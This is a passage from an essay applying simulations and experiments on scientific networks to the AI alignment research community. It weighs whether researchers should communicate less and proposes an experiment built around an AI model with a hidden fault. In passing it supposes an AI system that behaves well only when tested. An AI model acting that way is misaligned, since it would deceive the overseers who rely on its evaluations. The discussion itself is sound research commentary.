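Zollman's 2007 paper concluded that when accuracy matters above all else, "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals". Rosenstock and colleagues collected examples of other philosophers drawing on this work. Michael Strevens suggested that a few authoritative pronouncements could stifle the variety of approaches a problem needs. Igor Douven and Christoph Kelp wrote that it is not always best for everyone to have all the available information, and that some dogmatism may help.

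Rosenstock and colleagues reply that such models are "how-potentially" stories. A modeller can show that communication can do harm by finding one set of assumptions under which it does, but advising a field also requires reason to believe that the field meets those assumptions. Nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which models. Different assumptions can even reverse the advice. In a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, where some agents simply try to sway the others to their own view, better-connected communities do better.

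In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2021) consider limiting communication in practice, through fewer conferences, slower journals and less money for travel. They suspect that this would often do more harm than good. Scientists usually can't tell in advance whether a problem is hard enough for isolation to help, and too little contact can split a community into lasting camps. Withholding results also violates a central norm of science.

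They would rather act through funding. A funder could give most of its money to the theories that look best, reserve smaller sums for the others, and use long-term grants to protect laboratories that work on unpopular ideas. A lottery among good proposals would keep some variety without anyone having to predict which idea will succeed.

Wu and O'Connor accept temporary isolation in some cases. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced an image of a black hole, each used a different method and worked apart before comparing their pictures. The pictures were very similar, and this agreement was stronger evidence because no team had seen another's picture. Isolation helped the teams check a result, which is a different purpose from finding new ideas.

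Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared reducing connections between simulated scientists with four other influences on them, including the strength of their initial beliefs and the way they learn. They conclude that reducing connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and that improvements often take a lot of resources.

Zollman (2025) now writes, in the survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, that there is no unequivocal answer even to whether more connections are good or bad, and that many of the models' predictions remain untested. However, the survey lists the oil search among experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped a group. Groups in efficient networks did better in that experiment, so the experimental record supports the models less than the survey implies.

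### The argument applied to alignment

Few people seem to have applied these simulations explicitly to alignment, and those who come close mostly do so in informal online discussion. One version of the argument is that if members of a tight-knit community all try to keep up with every popular topic and its jargon, they have less time to specialise. This could happen even if nobody copied anyone's solution, so none of the experiments tests it.

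Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has strongly influenced AI safety. *We are incredibly homogenous*, an essay on its forum, argues that the movement's institutions select for similar people, which brings "short-term efficiency at the expense of long-term epistemic health". This trade-off resembles Lazer and Friedman's but has a different cause. People with the same training and assumptions may all start from similar solutions even if they never see one another's work, so removing links between them would not make their starting points more varied.

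In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe influences that shape the AI safety community as a whole, including web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. A prize can direct many people to the same question even if they have no contact with each other, so a map of links between researchers would not show its effect.

The available maps show a field that is only partly connected. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among researchers in AI safety, who concentrate on deceptive systems and catastrophic risks, and in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as bias. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the communities were equally large and people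 chose co-authors at random. A handful of people connect the two communities, and removing even a few of them from the network makes the separation much worse.

Roytburg and Miller want more bridges between the safety and ethics communities. Jonard and colleagues suggest that semi-isolated groups can balance diversity against the spread of good ideas, but this may not be a reason to welcome the gap. The simulated groups are all trying to answer the same question, while safety and ethics researchers disagree about what alignment means. The gap is also weak evidence of how closely safety researchers are connected to each other. Researchers read the work of far more colleagues than they write papers with, so coauthorship understates their exposure to each other's ideas.

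### Do people behave as the argument assumes?

Lazer and Friedman's version of the argument assumes that people abandon their own work for the best result they can see. Human groups have varied widely in how readily they do this. Players copied readily in the data scientists' competition, where the software prompted them to, and in the remedy game, where they lost points for staying behind. They copied much less in the early rounds of the oil search. The prediction depends heavily on the rate of copying, and nobody has measured that rate among alignment researchers.

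The agents also know how good each solution is. Human groups without this information can still converge too early, but they are likely to copy a popular belief instead of a high-scoring solution. In the murder mystery, for example, many complete networks settled on the false suspect. Cliques did well in the attack game, however, which also hid the scores, probably because people needed one another's clues.

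Another assumption is that people improve their solutions in small steps and never go backwards. The data scientists had to work this way, and the groups in complete networks got stuck. Oil-search players could jump anywhere, and short network paths did not hurt them. Real research lies somewhere in between. Wu and O'Connor point out that a laboratory with expensive, specialised equipment may find it very hard to change direction, while people who build computer models can change fairly easily. Much alignment research is theory or computer work, so its researchers are probably freer to start again than the data scientists were, though they may still hesitate to abandon years of work.

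Most of the simulations also keep each person's links fixed, whereas researchers choose whom to read. In the scatter-plot experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues, being able to choose their contacts made people more accurate, and they chose better when they could see how well others had done. But in several models described in Zollman's survey, people who prefer contacts with similar beliefs end up in groups with opposing beliefs.

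Finally, the agents use their links only to copy. People in the experiments also used links to pass on clues, borrow part of a route and avoid repeating a colleague's search. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) uses a simulation based on the history of chemistry to show that even a shared opinion about a theory can take more than one form.

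Their agents consider two theories of burning. In one, a burning solid releases a substance called phlogiston and gets lighter, and in the other, it takes up oxygen and gets heavier. Each agent holds a set of predictions under each theory and, separately, a probability that the theory is right. Eight agents measure how much gas the solid takes up, and eight measure the change in its mass, on which the theories disagree.

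When agents shared only their predictions under each theory, the mass group came to favour oxygen and the gas group phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Sharing these preferences helped because the mass group had the informative evidence. A group with misleading evidence could presumably spread its mistake too, but this was not tested.

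The argument therefore describes some human groups well, especially those that copy eagerly and cannot easily go back, but it describes people in general poorly.

### How alignment research differs from the laboratory

According to Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, mainstream AI research mostly demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment researchers must show that a system will not do certain things, even in circumstances they did not test. Passing a test is weak evidence if the system might behave well only when tested. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers use "alignment" for several different goals, and recommends that each paper state what it is trying to align and how it measures success.

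Without a common score, researchers cannot all copy the best result, which weakens Lazer and Friedman's version of the worry. But they can still follow whatever is prominent, as people did in the murder mystery, so the direction of the overall effect is unknown.

Mistakes will also last longer if nobody checks them. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is too small to rule out that as many as 28 per cent of alignment papers cite such a check. The measure also probably misses some checks, because a paper cannot cite a replication published after it. If checking is rare, there is more reason to worry that errors will spread. But other teams cannot check work they cannot see, so isolating researchers further could make the problem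 worse.

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, while research communities work for years. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, less efficient networks pull ahead late, so a longer period could strengthen the worry that efficient communication hurts problem solving. But over several years people can also notice that they are stuck, and newcomers can bring other ideas, so the overall effect is unknown. A deadline, however, clearly weakens the case for slowing communication. Sparse networks of simulated scientists take far longer to agree, and if alignment researchers need an answer before companies build much more capable systems, a slightly more reliable answer may come too late.

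**Expertise and collaboration.** A player can copy a number or recipe in seconds, but a mathematician impressed by an experimental result would need much longer to become a good experimenter. This slows copying and so weakens the worry about dense networks. Specialists can also use their links to draw on one another's skills, which made dense networks better in the simulation by Akçakır and colleagues. The evidence for this difference comes from models, because no network experiment has used human specialists with complementary skills.

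Expertise could also make people more stubborn, which in Zollman's models helps a dense network but can prevent agreement in a sparse one.

Players in the remedy game lost points when they left the line everyone else was following. A researcher who leaves a popular method may similarly lose grants or job offers, and Wu and O'Connor note that grant reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar proposals. Competition for credit creates an opposite incentive. In models by Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens, some scientists choose a less promising approach because having fewer rivals gives them a better chance of making the discovery. We don't know which incentive is stronger in alignment, and a few large funders could change the answer.

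Employers can also influence what researchers work on. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might have done. Companies can influence outside researchers too. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a list of research directions for people who wanted to do work that AI developers would find useful, and warned that the list was not comprehensive. Such a list could spread people across neglected problems or draw them away from problems it omits.

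In the murder mystery experiment, people at the centre gave their groups little help when they could not see the answers of people at the edge. This suggests that a prominent laboratory does more harm if it publishes advice without reading outsiders' work, but the comparison is loose because nobody at the centre of those groups controlled jobs or money.

Companies may also read everyone's results while keeping some of their own private. Wu and O'Connor describe a model in which a small group does this and reaches the truth more often than the rest of the community. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer testing poor options, and the private group learns from those tests. In this model, less communication mainly benefits the people who withhold their results.

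### AI agents in the research community

If everyone in a field asks the same AI system for advice, an idea can reach all of them at once, so a sparse network among the researchers would do little to keep their ideas different. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated this situation on a rugged landscape like Lazer and Friedman's.

The simulated scientists each make a series of yes-or-no research decisions, but have the expertise to change only some of them without help. They can copy their most successful neighbour or ask an AI system, which can advise on only part of the problem. In drug discovery, for example, it might help predict chemical properties but not decide how to involve patients in a trial.

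When the system gave every scientist the same advice, the advice helped only if it concerned a nearly independent part of the problem and scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise the community converged too early and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only on problems that had such a part. Advice tailored to each scientist's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions. Fazelpour and colleagues caution that real systems could tailor their advice only if researchers documented much that they now leave unwritten.

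Studies of people suggest a modest effect in the same direction. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that using AI made people's ideas slightly more alike. The effect was stronger when the task restricted what counted as a suitable idea. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) likewise describes AI as improving individuals' work but reducing variety across the group.

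AI agents that do the research themselves may behave differently. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined agents that carry out whole empirical studies and found that they used diverse methods but reached consistent findings. By contrast, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports experiments with coordination games and warns that what makes language-model agents good at coordinating also makes them fragile when a group benefits from varied actions. The language-model players in the oil search are an example, since nearly all of them opened with the same move.

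On balance, AI agents give more reason to worry that a field will settle on an answer too early, but the danger comes more from researchers sharing the same tools than from links between colleagues. Using different AI systems, tailoring their advice or giving them different instructions would address this more directly than having colleagues talk less.

### A promising method that nobody can score

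Suppose 100 researchers are considering a new method for detecting deception in AI systems. They have all seen three successful demonstrations on small models, but nobody can test the method on the dangerous systems it is meant for. A demonstration succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the method would work on the dangerous systems and 80 per cent of the time if it would not. The three successes multiply the odds that it would work by (0.9/0.8)³, or 1.42. Someone who began with even odds should now be 59 per cent confident.

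A newcomer has not seen the demonstrations but notices ten colleagues using the method. The newcomer treats each colleague's choice as a separate judgement that is 1.5 times as likely if the method works as if it does not. Ten such judgements multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which turns even odds into 98 per cent confidence. But all ten colleagues are relying on the same three demonstrations, so the newcomer should be no more than 59 per cent confident. If the newcomer had seen only two colleagues using the method, the same mistake would have led to 69 per cent confidence.

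Seeing fewer endorsements would help this newcomer, but seeing the demonstrations would help more. The example exaggerates the effect of endorsements if real people give less weight to their colleagues' opinions, as many participants did in the hidden-state experiment by Agranov and colleagues.

The data scientists' competition is the best human evidence for sparse networks, but it hardly applies here because its participants copied models with visibly better scores, and these researchers have no scores to compare. For the same reason, the oil search does not show that close contact is safe for them. Zollman's model applies only if people who use rival methods keep producing informative results. If the available tests barely distinguish a good method from a bad one, as in this example, further testing will change opinions slowly in any network.

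The murder mystery is much closer to the example, because participants could see which answer was popular but not whether it was right. They disagreed with a single neighbour far more often than with eight who all agreed with each other. However, every group eventually received a decisive clue, and the researchers in the example may never get one.

The remedy game is relevant if the field will later need to combine the popular method with a rival one. It would then matter that somebody keeps working on the rival, even if it looks worse for years. Nobody can tell from the demonstrations whether the field will need to combine them. Wu and O'Connor give a medical example of the same difficulty, in which doctors stop using a drug that looks inferior, although it would have been extremely effective combined with another treatment.

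The results of the attack game support sharing the evidence itself. Together with those of the murder mystery, they fit Shore and colleagues' untested suggestion about facts and theories. In this example, the researchers would circulate their data and failed tests widely but at first form their opinions of the method separately.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Tales of rebellion against externally opaque meritocracies* finds much theoretical alignment research hard to put into words and expects that at least half the community would disagree with any general summary of it. Researchers cannot easily share evidence separately from opinions if they disagree about what the evidence is.

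### What a closer experiment would need

An experiment closer to alignment research would need a problem whose answer the experimenters know but participants cannot check until the end. The experimenters could, for example, hide a fault in an AI model and ask communities of researchers to decide whether the model is safe. One inspection method would give impressive early demonstrations but miss the fault, and a less attractive method would eventually find it. Participants should have different skills, several weeks to work, and freedom to abandon a method and return to it later.

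The experimenters would have to vary separately whether participants see one another's test results and whether they see which method the others favour, with some communities seeing both and some neither. This would show whether a community goes wrong because evidence spreads too fast or because opinions do. Another comparison could give all members of a community either the same AI assistant or assistants with different instructions. Rewards should depend partly on other participants' opinions, as grants and jobs do in real research communities.

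Such an experiment would be expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two arrangements, researchers would need about 26 communities in each. With 12 people per community, that is 624 participants, and skilled ones would be hard to find. If every community worked on two problems, one under each arrangement, about 15 communities or 180 people might be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a community's two scores. This design also assumes that people who had fallen for the attractive method once would be just as likely to fall for it again. That is doubtful, so half the communities should start with each arrangement.
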